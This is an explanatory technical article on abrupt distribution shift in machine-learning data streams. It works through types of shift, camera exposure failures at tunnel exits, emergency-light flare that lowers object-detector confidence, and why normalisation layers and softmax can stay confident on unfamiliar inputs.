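# Abrupt distribution shift in live sensor and web data streams

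## Live data streams and the ways they change

Abrupt distribution shift is a change in the data reaching a machine-learning model that happens faster than the system around the model can respond. A car leaving a tunnel is a simple example. Its camera produces a stream, meaning inputs that reach a running model one after another, at perhaps thirty frames a second. Inside the tunnel, the frames are dark and most of the light comes from rows of lamps. A second later, they show sky, sunlit asphalt and hard shadows. Neither the model nor what counts as a truck has changed, but few of the pixel values the model receives resemble those from a moment before.

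*Zeus* (2020) describes a self-driving car of the same name that a University of Toronto team built for a student competition. The test course had a ten-metre tunnel with a traffic light beyond it. Before the tunnel, the car's detector classified the light as green. Once the car was inside, the camera's auto-exposure (the control loop that sets shutter time and gain from the brightness of earlier frames) over-exposed the scene outside. The detector then classified the light as red, and the car slowed down unnecessarily. The error happened to be a cautious one, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that. Simulations in *JOCA* (2025), a study of camera design, show a related weakness in exposure control that relies only on the previous frame, which often saturates the image when darkness changes abruptly to light.

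### What a test score covers

To build a traffic-light detector, engineers collect images, label each with the correct answer, such as "green", and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The pattern of inputs and labels in that collection is the training distribution. The engineers then measure accuracy on images they held back, usually from the same collection. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers traditionally freeze the model at deployment and expect it to perform reliably without further change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption behind this practice, which is that the data a model receives in use follow the same distribution as its training data.

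A detector's overall accuracy depends on the mix of frames it receives. Suppose a hypothetical detector is right on 98% of daylight frames and 60% of tunnel frames. If tunnel frames make up 1% of the test images, its test accuracy is 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 60% = 97.6%. On a route where they make up a fifth of the frames, its accuracy is 90.4%, and while the car is in a tunnel, its accuracy is 60%.

Developers can alter test images to add conditions the originals may lack. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a study of driving models that combine vision, language and action, multiplies the brightness of every camera image by 0.4 or 1.6 to imitate tunnel entry and glare. Applying one factor to the whole image only roughly reproduces what happened to Zeus, because the tunnel and the street outside it needed different exposures.

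### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives how often each pairing of the two occurs, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the one in use. The joint distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is how common each input is and p(y|x) is how likely each label is given the input. It can also be factored as p(y)p(x|y), where p(y) is how common each label is and p(x|y) is how likely each input is given the label. The main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

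In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. Rain and snow produce unfamiliar images but do not change what counts as a car. A web equivalent is an online shop whose advertising suddenly attracts much younger customers. If people of a given age and income still buy what such people bought before, only the mix of customers has changed. A model can still fail under covariate shift because it may have learned the relation between x and y poorly where it had few training examples.

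Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) holds. At a stadium gate, a camera may record nine vehicles for every pedestrian during a match and the reverse after the final whistle, though each pedestrian looks much as pedestrians did before. For a web example with numbers, take a shop that screens orders for fraud. Suppose the billing and delivery addresses differ in 80% of fraudulent orders and 5% of honest ones. When 1% of orders are fraudulent, the chance that an order with differing addresses is a fraud is

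(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 14%.

If an organised gang raises the share of fraud to 10% overnight, using the same methods, that chance rises to 64%. A model that still assumes the old rate will approve orders that now need checking.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input calls for a different label than before. For example, when a road authority reverses a traffic lane for the evening rush, a camera view of the empty lane that was correctly labeled "free to use" at noon should now be labeled "keep out". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives a web example in which a news reader is assigned to write about meat prices in New Zealand, and the same articles that were irrelevant to her in the morning become relevant.

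These kinds of shift can overlap. In the fraud example, p(y|x) changed too, from 14% to 64%, although the frauds looked the same. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that p(y) cannot change unless p(x) or p(y|x) also changes. They also give an example of concept shift that is not label shift. Two products, a and b, each make up half of a factory's output, and a tenth of each is defective. The factory then halves product a's defect rate. The mix of products is unchanged, so p(x) is fixed, but product a's share of the defective items drops from a half to a third, so p(x|y) has changed. An engineer needs to know which factor stayed the same, because that is the part of the old model worth keeping.

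Cerqueira and colleagues point out that operators can detect a change in p(x) from the inputs alone, but typically need labels to detect a change in p(y|x), and in deployment labels often arrive late or never.

The literature has many names for a change in p(y|x). *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of drift detectors, lists seven, including real concept drift, conditional shift and population drift. Webb and colleagues call the change class drift. Barboza and colleagues call it distributional shift, which is easy to confuse with distribution shift, the general term for any difference between training and live data.

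### Sudden, slow, returning and brief changes

Cerqueira and colleagues define a shift's width as the distance between its start and end points in the stream, and an abrupt shift has width zero. Few physical changes are instantaneous, so Webb and colleagues define the term more loosely, calling a shift abrupt if it completes within some limit δ that depends on the stream. A sensible δ is the time the system needs to respond. Dusk lasts perhaps half an hour, which is slow for a camera exposure loop that corrects itself many times a second, while a week of panic buying is abrupt for a retail demand model retrained once a month.

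A gradual shift leaves time to react, and in one common form the old and new conditions coexist for a while. Webb and colleagues describe technicians who replace a faulty node in a sensor network and switch between the old and new units while they test the replacement. If a fraction f of the readings comes from the new unit, the stream follows the mixture

p = (1 − f) p_old + f p_new,

with f climbing from 0 to 1. Early on, when f is 0.05, one reading in twenty looks odd, and an operator could easily take it for noise.

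Some conditions in a data stream recur. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the example of public transport, where weekday and weekend travel alternate. In *Recurrent Concept Drifts on Data Streams*, Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues distinguish periodic recurrence, such as the seasons, from recurrence at random times. An operator can prepare for both by keeping data or a model from the last occurrence, but can predict when to reuse it only if the recurrence is periodic.

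Some changes last only briefly. Webb and colleagues use the example of Cyber Monday, the day of online discounts after Thanksgiving in the United States, when a shop's sales look like those of hardly any other day in the year. They distinguish such a blip, which is a short run of related readings, from an outlier, which is a single odd reading. A system that adapts quickly may refit its model to Monday's shoppers and then perform badly on Tuesday unless something restores the old version.

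One stretch of road can combine several of these patterns. For *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021), researchers drove a test car around a closed route in London, Ontario, with two tunnel passages of roughly eighty metres each. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, a car would clear such a tunnel in under three seconds. The change in light is abrupt and brief, and it recurs on every lap. At the exit, the light changes abruptly in the opposite direction before a slow system has adjusted to the entrance.

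### Where a change begins

A shift in the data can start in the world, in the sensor, or in the software between the two. Nightfall and people hoarding goods are changes in the world. Mud on a lens changes the sensor, as does a replacement node with a slightly different calibration. Software changes are easier to overlook because they can happen without any change outside the computer. If an update switches a hospital data feed from Fahrenheit to Celsius, a fever of 102 degrees appears as 38.9, which a model trained on Fahrenheit would classify as severe hypothermia. When a website adds an option to a page, as Webb and colleagues note, a model that predicts which option a visitor will choose encounters a label that was not in its training data.

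The origins can also act in sequence. In the Zeus incident, the dark tunnel was a change in the world, and the auto-exposure software then washed out the traffic light.

Operators need to find the cause of a shift because the same statistical change can call for different remedies. If a camera's frames become 30% darker, the sun may have gone behind a hill, dirt may have covered the lens, or an update may have lowered the gain. The remedy is to adapt in the first case, clean the lens in the second and undo the update in the third, and an operator cannot tell which applies from average brightness alone. Barboza and colleagues make a similar argument about causes. In one of their examples, with invented numbers added here, a treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, from 70% to 90% in mild cases and from 20% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors give it to 80% of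 severe patients and 20% of mild ones. When half the patients are severe, 50% of the treated recover against 60% of the untreated, so the treatment looks harmful. If an epidemic then raises the severe share to 80%, the figures become 43% and 45%. To a model without data on severity, this change in the link between treatment and recovery would look like concept shift, even though the treatment works as well as before.

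### From onset to recovery

Four moments mark the course of a shift. Onset is when the live data first depart from the training distribution. Detection is when an alarm goes off or a person notices the change. Response is when the system's behaviour changes, for instance when a car slows or an engineer switches off a faulty feed. Recovery is when the error rate returns to an acceptable level. The detection delay is the time from onset to detection. Until the response takes effect, the system keeps acting on outputs that may be wrong.

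A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres if it takes three seconds to detect a shift and respond to it. Detecting the shift half a second sooner saves 15 metres. However, faster detection can be less accurate. Cerqueira and colleagues observe that a detector generally becomes more accurate as it gathers more data, which takes time.

For a web-fed system, one whose inputs come from online behaviour or data feeds, the effect of a delay is measured in decisions rather than metres. If a shop screens 2,000 orders an hour, gets an alarm six hours after a shift, and corrects its rule four hours later, 20,000 orders have passed through a faulty model. The shop may also take much longer to recover than to respond. It can limit the damage the same day by sending doubtful orders to human reviewers, but it can't retrain the model on the new frauds until it learns which orders were fraudulent.

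### How an average hides a bad spell

A model that is right on 95% of frames for 97% of the time and on 20% of frames for the rest has an average accuracy of 0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 20% = 92.75%, which looks only slightly worse than 95%. Over an hour's drive, though, the bad 3% amounts to 108 seconds, which could be consecutive. In that time, a car using the model and moving at 30 metres per second would travel more than three kilometres while the model got four in five frames wrong.

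Driving software tolerates scattered errors much better than clustered ones, because a component called a tracker carries each object over from frame to frame and bridges short gaps. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a scenario in which a car approaches another that has stopped ahead. The tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If every wrong frame is a missed detection, misses are independent, and the 7.25% of errors are spread evenly over the drive, the chance that any given run of nine frames is all misses is about 6 in 100 billion. During the bad spell, when 80% of frames are wrong, the chance is 0.8⁹, or 13%. Real misses tend to cluster further, since whatever hid the car in one frame is usually still there in the next. At thirty frames a second, the fourteen misses that end in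 a crash take less than half a second, and a model that made no other mistake in an hour would still be right on 99.99% of frames.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the worst error may matter more than the average one in fast-changing surroundings. Their driving simulations separately control the share of time for which an object goes undetected and the mean length of each gap, up to ten seconds. Two simulated drives can therefore have the same detection rate even if one loses an object briefly every few frames and the other misses a car for ten seconds at a stretch. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also criticizes existing measures for not adequately reflecting how errors develop over time. A simple improvement is to report the lowest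 accuracy over any ten-second window alongside the mean. For the model with the 108-second spell, the lowest accuracy would be about 20%.

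## What a sudden lighting change does to a camera

A camera can record only a limited range of brightness in one frame, and its software has to set that range before the shutter opens. If the light changes faster than the software can adjust it, the frames lose detail before they reach any trained model.

### From scene to pixel

Each pixel on a sensor collects light while the shutter is open, and the camera's electronics multiply the result by a gain. *JOCA* gives the value of a pixel as

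I = E × G × φ,

where E is the shutter time, G is the gain and φ is the rate at which light reaches the pixel. An 8-bit image stores I as a whole number from 0 to 255. When the product exceeds 255, the camera records 255, which engineers call clipping or saturation. A pixel that should read 300 and a neighbour that should read 3,000 both come out as 255, so a lit lamp can vanish against a bright sky. Colour suffers too, because a colour camera measures red, green and blue separately. If all three clip, a green lamp turns white.

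Dynamic range describes the span between the darkest and brightest light in a scene, or the span a camera can record in one frame. Engineers give it in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 log10(brightest / darkest).

A brightness ratio of 1,000:1 is 60 dB, and 1,000,000:1 is 120 dB. Photographers measure brightness range in stops, each of which is a doubling of light, or about 6 dB. The levels from 1 to 255 in an 8-bit image span 48 dB, or eight stops. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues, 2026) studies cameras at a tunnel exit and puts the range of such a scene at up to 120 dB, or about 20 stops. The software can choose which eight stops the image covers, but the other twelve come out white or black.

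The software can brighten an image with a longer shutter time or a higher gain, and both have a cost. A longer shutter time blurs anything that moves. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 15 centimetres during an exposure of 5 milliseconds and 1.5 metres during one of 50 milliseconds, the longest that *JOCA* allows. Gain amplifies noise along with the picture. In *JOCA*'s model, the variance of the noise in a pixel is

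σ² = (G/G₀) σp² I + (G/G₀)² σr²,

where σp describes the random arrival of light, σr describes thermal noise in the electronics, and G₀ is the gain at which the researchers calibrated the camera. Suppose the software cuts the shutter time to a quarter and raises the gain fourfold from G₀, so that I stays the same. The light term of the variance then grows fourfold and the thermal term sixteenfold. Since the visible speckle goes with the square root of the variance, it becomes two to four times as strong.

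Simulated driving tests in *JOCA* show how this trade-off can hurt an object detector. When the researchers multiplied the noise by 20, a learned exposure controller lengthened the shutter time, and motion blur increased. The detector's mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed and false detections) fell from 0.318 to 0.234 on a camera with very small pixels. It fell only from 0.289 to 0.276 on a camera whose pixels had nearly six times the area and so needed less time to collect the same light.

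### The auto-exposure loop

After each frame, auto-exposure adjusts the camera's settings to bring the image closer to a target brightness. A simple version that *JOCA* uses for comparison has a target mean pixel value of 127.5, half the maximum. It multiplies the product of shutter time and gain by 127.5 divided by the measured mean, and splits the change equally between the two. If the mean is 32, the factor is about 4, so both settings double.

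Some loops correct only part of the error in each frame. This keeps the picture from flickering whenever a white lorry passes, but it slows the response to a real change. Suppose a scene suddenly becomes 64 times brighter, which is six stops, and the loop removes a quarter of the remaining error per frame. After n frames, the error in stops is

6 × 0.75ⁿ.

The exposure error is 1.07 stops after six frames and 0.80 after seven, so the auto-exposure loop needs seven frames to come within one stop of the right exposure. At 30 frames per second, that takes 0.23 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 7 metres.

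This calculation holds only if the loop can measure the whole error, and clipping prevents that. If an evenly lit scene had a mean of 127.5 before the change, its mean should now be 8,160, but the camera records 255. Since 255 is twice the target, the loop measures an error of one stop when the true error is six. It therefore removes only a quarter of a stop per frame until the true error has fallen to one stop. Removing those five stops takes 20 frames, or 0.67 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 20 metres.

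Removing the smoothing would not solve the problem. The rule in *JOCA* makes its full correction at once, so without clipping it would undo a 64-fold change in a single frame. But when every pixel is clipped at 255, the correction factor is 127.5/255, so the rule can only halve the exposure each frame and needs six frames. A change towards darkness has no equivalent limit at first. If the scene becomes 64 times darker, the mean falls to about 2 and the rule calculates a correction of about 64, although noise and rounding make this estimate rough.

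Another weakness remains even when the loop has had plenty of time. Imagine a camera inside a tunnel, with daylight beyond the exit 64 times as bright as the walls. When the opening fills a quarter of the frame, the average-brightness rule settles at a point where the walls read 85 and the daylight clips:

0.25 × 255 + 0.75 × 85 = 127.5.

A quarter of the picture is pure white even though the mean brightness is exactly on target. By the same arithmetic, the opening stays pure white until it fills about 49% of the frame.

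That probably explains why the Zeus car misread the traffic light beyond its tunnel, although *Zeus* does not specify the camera's exposure rule. A faster exposure loop with the same target would have reached the same bad exposure sooner.

### Measurements at tunnel exits

Gamache and colleagues tested how a camera affects visual SLAM, software that estimates a vehicle's position and builds a map by matching distinctive points between images. They mounted two synchronised cameras on a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car and drove it through a tunnel under a road. The light level was 30 lux inside the tunnel and 80,000 lux outside, a ratio of about 2,700:1, or more than eleven stops.

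The small car averaged only 4.3 metres per second, so the researchers slowed the cameras to four frames a second. The car then moved about 1.1 metres between frames, as a full-sized car would at 32 metres per second with a camera running at 30 frames a second. They drove the route five times with each exposure method and calculated the true path from a laser scanner and motion sensors, which do not depend on lighting.

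With ordinary auto-exposure, almost every pixel clipped at the exit, and the number of reliable matches fell to nearly zero for about a second, or about four frames. A full-sized car with a camera running at 30 frames per second would record four frames in 0.13 seconds, but would travel the same distance, about four metres. The camera recovered in fewer frames than the evenly lit example would suggest. Real scenes contain shadows that do not clip, and some daylight enters the view before the car reaches the exit.

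The researchers measured position error over stretches of five metres. Two existing SLAM programs, cuVSLAM and AirSLAM, had errors of 9.80 and 11.04 metres, about twice the distance travelled, which means they had lost their position altogether. A third, ORB-SLAM3, lost track in every run.

The tunnel entrance did not disrupt any of the exposure methods. Gamache and colleagues attribute this to the light falling more gradually. The clipping arithmetic suggests another reason, because a loop can measure underexposure more easily than overexposure. Simulations in *JOCA* show the same asymmetry. The saturation mentioned earlier followed abrupt switches from night to day, while objects were about as easy to detect after a switch from day to night as in constant darkness. However, *JOCA* shows the abrupt changes only in example images, so the size of the effect is unknown.

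Entering a tunnel can be easy for one task and still cause problems for another. SLAM can use points on the tunnel walls, which auto-exposure renders well once the car is inside. The Zeus car needed to read a lamp in the daylight beyond the tunnel, and it made its mistake after entering. A tunnel test that measures only position error would miss that mistake.

Speed had a large effect in the 2026 experiments. When Gamache and colleagues used higher frame rates to imitate a slower car, auto-exposure did about as well as their own method. Auto-exposure's error rose sharply as the distance between frames grew. A limited range of settings probably didn't cause this error, because the cameras could vary shutter time by a factor of about 260 and gain by about 250. Together these give 16 stops, which is more than the difference in light between the tunnel and the street.

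The errors in metres are probably larger than they would be in a production car. To isolate the effect of the images, the researchers left out motion sensors and assumed that the vehicle stands still, instead of the usual assumption that a moving vehicle keeps moving. Many vehicles could use their wheel speed and motion sensors to estimate their movement during a few blank frames, though those sensors cannot detect a traffic light or pedestrian that the camera misses.

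### Flashing emergency lights

A tunnel changes the light once on entry and once on exit, while the flashing lights on an emergency vehicle change it repeatedly. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *PaniCar*, after 16 documented incidents in which Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems to film cars fitted with flashing roof lights. Two of the systems were built into cars, a Tesla Model 3 and a car from a manufacturer the paper does not name. The other five were add-on systems from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing.

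The researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector, so they ran four openly available ones, YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, on the recordings. Each detector gives every object it finds a confidence between 0 and 1, and the driving software ignores anything below a chosen threshold. In the Tesla footage of a white Honda Civic, confidence stayed above 0.9 while the roof lights were off. Once the lights were flashing, it repeatedly dipped below 0.4 for YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In one frame, SSD's confidence was 0.03, compared with 0.98 in a frame without the lights. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would have ignored the car in such frames.

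Feldman and colleagues attribute the dips to lens flare, light that scatters inside a lens and spreads across the image. Flare changes the recorded colours of the car even where no pixel clips. To check this, they pointed a light sensor at a blue roof light and found a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second. The confidence of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate.

At that rate, a cycle lasts 0.77 seconds, or 23 frames at 30 frames a second. If the flash kept the detector's confidence below the threshold for half of each cycle, the detector would miss the car in eleven or twelve consecutive frames. The tracker in the earlier stopped-car scenario lost its target after nine. Feldman and colleagues also ran three common trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, on Faster R-CNN's detections, and none of them made up for the lost detections.

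The effect on detection depended on the type of light. The researchers used the AZDOME camera to film seven flash patterns from each of two light sets. In the recording they present for the blue set, Faster R-CNN found the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90% of frames. With the red and blue set, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. An engineer could lower the confidence threshold to detect the car in those frames, but the detector would then report more objects that do not exist.

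Flashing lights on a car lowered Faster R-CNN's detection confidence more in the dark. With a phone camera five metres from the car, the lowest confidence was 0.95 in strong daylight and 0.59 in the dark. The researchers then filmed in the dark at ten shutter times from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second and found that confidence fluctuated more at longer shutter times. This suggests that auto-exposure could worsen the problem at night, because it lengthens the shutter time to brighten a dark road and so lets in more light from the next flash.

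Changing the phone's frame rate from 24 to 120 frames a second made no difference. Raising the ISO setting, which increases gain, reduced the swings, which is odd because gain amplifies flare as much as the rest of the picture. The phone may have shortened its shutter time as the ISO rose, and Feldman and colleagues do not say that they held the shutter time fixed.

They also developed a software fix called Caracetamol. One neural network removes the flash artefacts from each frame, and a copy of the object detector, retrained on night scenes with artificial flashes, processes the cleaned frame. The original detector still processes the uncleaned frame, in case cleaning removes an object that it would have detected. A final step combines the two sets of detections.

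The researchers tested the cleaning network and retrained detectors on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles:

| Detector | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Share above 0.5 before | Share above 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

For Faster R-CNN, retraining accounted for nearly all the gain, since the retrained detector reached 0.80 without the cleaning step. YOLOv3 needed both retraining and cleaning, because retraining alone raised its average only to 0.54. Even with both steps, its improvement depended on the confidence threshold. The share of YOLOv3 detections above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a system with a strict threshold would have detected fewer cars. None of the reported measures includes false detections, which a detector with generally higher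 confidence might produce more often.

Removing flare does not necessarily help a detector. Feldman and colleagues tried four existing methods for improving the look of photographs, and the best gave Faster R-CNN an average confidence of 0.59, slightly lower than with no treatment. Three of the four also took more than 40 milliseconds per frame, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. Caracetamol's cleaning step took about 5 milliseconds. On one graphics card, cleaning and detection together took 26 milliseconds with the retrained YOLOv3 and 37 with Faster R-CNN. Those times exclude the original detector, which the full design also runs.

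These experiments do not establish why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues did not have the cars' detection software, the crash footage or the investigation reports. They analysed recordings, so they did not test whether a car would brake. They do not explain why radar failed to detect the parked vehicles, and they note that driver distraction had already been identified as a primary cause. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded inappropriately to flashing emergency lights, but did not say that flare was the cause. NHTSA has separately investigated Tesla's driving software in poor visibility.

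### Remedies before the network

Software can brighten a dark image or adjust its contrast after capture, but it cannot restore detail lost to clipping. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* reports tests of a transformation meant to make images less sensitive to lighting. On tunnel sections in London, Ontario, with the camera's built-in exposure control, the transformation reduced the average minimum number of matched points between frames from 54 to 10. Changing how the camera captures the scene is more promising.

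Bracketing means taking frames at several exposures in quick succession. Three 8-bit exposures set six stops apart would cover 8 + 6 + 6 = 20 stops, about the range of the tunnel exit. Gamache and colleagues adjust the spacing as the car drives. One control loop sets the darkest exposure so that 1% of pixels have values above 250. Another sets the brightest so that 1% have values below 5, and a middle exposure lies halfway between. The loops still react late, but when the car comes out of the tunnel, the darkest exposure is already closer to the right one for daylight.

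With the paper's own SLAM program, adaptive bracketing reduced the error at the exit from 4.97 metres to 1.10. Fixed bracketing, which takes three exposures with fixed settings, gave an error of 3.73 metres. Merging the adaptive exposures into one high dynamic range image gave 2.91 metres, because the car's movement between exposures distorted the merged image. On indoor and forest routes with steadier light, adaptive bracketing kept errors low, but fixed bracketing disrupted the two existing programs because its widely spaced exposures made consecutive frames too different to match.

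Bracketing leaves longer gaps between frames of the same exposure. The camera repeats the order dark, middle, bright, middle, so only every fourth frame is dark. At 30 frames a second, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 4 metres between dark frames. If a traffic light is readable only in the dark frames, the detector gets a quarter of the usual chances to classify it. The rest of the system also has to handle the alternating brightness. AirSLAM, which was not designed for bracketed frames, reduced its error only from 11.04 to 6.21 metres, and the program that reached 1.10 metres does not yet run in real time.

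High-dynamic-range sensors can avoid the time gap between exposures. Some give neighbouring pixels different exposures, but if four exposures share the sensor equally, each gets only a quarter of the pixels. Others read out two exposures together. Gamache and colleagues note that such sensors are not common on robots and that adapting their exposures to the scene remains an open problem. They did not test one at the tunnel, so their results do not show whether it would have worked better than bracketing. After the traffic-light error, the Zeus team suggested using cameras with a better dynamic range, as well as using several cameras with different exposure settings. Multiple cameras can take their pictures at the same moment, but they add hardware and view the scene from slightly different positions.

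Predictive exposure changes the settings before the light changes. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021) trained a network to choose the next shutter time and gain from the three most recent frames and their settings. The training images came from two identical cameras mounted side by side, one using reference settings and the other using random variations of up to 50%. Software searched the next four pairs of frames for the settings that gave the most distinctive points and the most matches, and used those settings as the training target, so no one had to label the images.

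In road tests, the network raised the gain before the car entered a tunnel and reduced it before the exit. The SLAM program ORB-SLAM2 kept track in all eight runs with the network. With built-in exposure control, it lost track in all eight because of overexposed frames at the exit. Six of the runs were on a London route that had also supplied training data, so the two in an unfamiliar Toronto tunnel are a better test of whether the method generalises.

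Prediction works with an ordinary camera, but training it is laborious. A recording cannot show what a different shutter time would have captured, so the researchers had to collect nearly 59,000 images on real roads. The method also needs some visible sign of what is coming. A tunnel exit grows in the frame as the car approaches, but the previous frames may not show that a parked ambulance is about to switch on its lights. Even with a perfect prediction, the camera still takes one exposure at a time, and an exposure that covers eight stops cannot capture the full range of a scene that spans 20.

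A car can use a map to anticipate a lighting change. The Zeus team proposed using information about the surroundings to schedule camera exposure in tunnels. To detect a traffic light beyond the exit, the camera could briefly expose for the daylight, leaving the tunnel walls dark. This would require an accurate map and position, and the car would have to rely on other frames or sensors to detect obstacles inside the tunnel.

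Adding light narrows the gap between bright and dark parts of a scene. In *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk*, Turkar, Kim and Dantu (2025) fitted a four-legged robot with a 50-watt lamp and sent it through a dark, 66-metre drainage pipe under the Erie Canal in New York State. Their system, NightHawk, tries combinations of lamp power and shutter time, scores each image by how well software can find and match points in it, and uses the scores to choose the next combination. It starts a new search when the score stays too low for several frames.

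Running the lamp at full power helped, but it caused reflections from the wet walls and a sudden drop in image quality at the entrance. The average length of a feature track, a measure of how long software could follow a point, was 2.33 with auto-exposure and no lamp, 4.70 with the lamp at full power, and 6.94 with NightHawk. NightHawk also reduced motion blur by cutting the shutter time from about 15 milliseconds with auto-exposure and no lamp to about 8.

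Each search took at least 20 seconds, during which the system could stop the robot. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 600 metres in that time. The 50-watt lamp was also a large load for a robot with a total power output of 150 watts. Turkar and colleagues want to replace the search with a learned method that chooses the settings in one step. Even then, a lamp could help only by brightening the inside of a tunnel, because it cannot darken the daylight outside.

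For a car leaving a tunnel at speed, bracketing has the best direct evidence of outperforming ordinary auto-exposure, although only for estimating position. Prediction is easier to add to an existing camera and has worked in full-sized tunnels, but it fails if the change comes without warning. Using both would let the camera prepare for a visible exit and keep a spare exposure for unexpected changes. The detector would still need to handle the resulting images, because a dark bracket may preserve a traffic light but have very different brightness statistics from the training images. That difference can disrupt normalisation layers, the parts of a network that rescale their inputs using a mean and a spread.

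## What unfamiliar lighting and surroundings do to a trained network

An image network processes a frame in layers, each combining numbers from the one before. Training adjusts the weights in each layer to the range of numbers it usually receives. A dark frame can produce numbers outside that range from the first layer on.

### A dark frame in a normalisation layer

A normalisation layer subtracts a mean μ from each input x and divides the result by a spread σ, the standard deviation:

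z = (x − μ) / σ.

*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) describes how batch normalisation, a widely used form of normalisation, obtains its mean and variance. During training, the layer calculates them from each small batch of images. After training, it uses stored values from the training data. On familiar images, the stored and current values are almost the same, so using the stored ones normally does no harm.

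Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a layer has a stored mean of 0.45 and a stored spread of 0.25, which are typical values for photographs. An ordinary daylight frame leaves the layer with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Now a dark frame arrives with a mean of 0.05 and a spread of 0.03. Its new mean and spread are

(0.05 − 0.45) / 0.25 = −1.6 and 0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12.

The next layer receives values centred on −1.6, with 12% of the contrast on which the engineers trained it.

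The offset and the lost contrast do different kinds of damage. In many networks the next step is a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. About half the values in a daylight frame are positive and pass through. In the dark frame, a value would have to lie 13 spreads above the mean to be positive, so nearly the whole street becomes zero. A lit lamp with a brightness of 0.6 still comes out at +0.6, but the housing and pole around it are gone. (Real layers also apply a learned scale and offset, which moves the cut-off.)

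A filter that finds edges by subtracting neighbouring pixels cancels the offset, but its output still shrinks with the loss of contrast. An edge that produced a value of 2 in daylight now produces 0.24, so a later layer that responds only to values above 0.5 would miss it.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, point out that later layers depend on correctly normalised inputs, so a disturbance in one layer spreads to those after it. When they altered a network's test images, they found that the further its internal statistics moved, the higher its error rate was. The statistics moved most in early and late layers that reduce the image's resolution.

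Many newer networks, including most transformers, normalize using the mean and spread of the current input, so they have no stored values to go out of date. This corrects a uniform loss of brightness or contrast, but it amplifies noise along with the picture and can't restore clipped pixels.

### Why the output can stay confident

A classifier's last layer produces one score for each label. A function called softmax then turns the scores s into probabilities that sum to one:

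pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

A hypothetical traffic-light classifier has the labels green, amber and red. In daylight, a green light gets scores of 8, 2 and 1, and softmax gives green a probability of 99.7%. In a dark frame, the scores fall to −4, −7 and −8. All three have dropped by at least 9, which might have served as a warning, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so green still gets 94%. The classifier has no label for unfamiliar input, so it has to classify even an unlit traffic light, such as one in a San Francisco power cut, as green, amber or red.

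*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that overconfidence can get worse as inputs move farther from the training data. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input x, Vx + a. If x is multiplied by a growing number t, it eventually stays in one region, where the scores are tVx + a. The gaps between scores then usually grow in proportion to t. For example, with two labels and a gap of 2t, the leading label has a probability of 88% at t = 1 and 99.995% at t = 5.

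Camera images limit this effect because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. In the normalisation example, no pixel can go below −1.8 or above 2.2. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that arbitrarily high confidence is impossible on such bounded inputs. The theorem therefore does not predict high confidence on any particular dark street, but it does mean that nothing in the design of these networks forces confidence down as inputs become stranger.

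An obvious remedy for overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is to add a label for them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds such a label and proves that it scores higher than the ordinary labels on inputs far enough from the training data. An image of an underexposed street may not be far enough from that data for the guarantee to apply.

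Object detectors can return no detections, but this means "no object here", not "cannot tell". That may be why flashing emergency lights lowered the detectors' confidence in a parked car instead of producing a confident wrong label.

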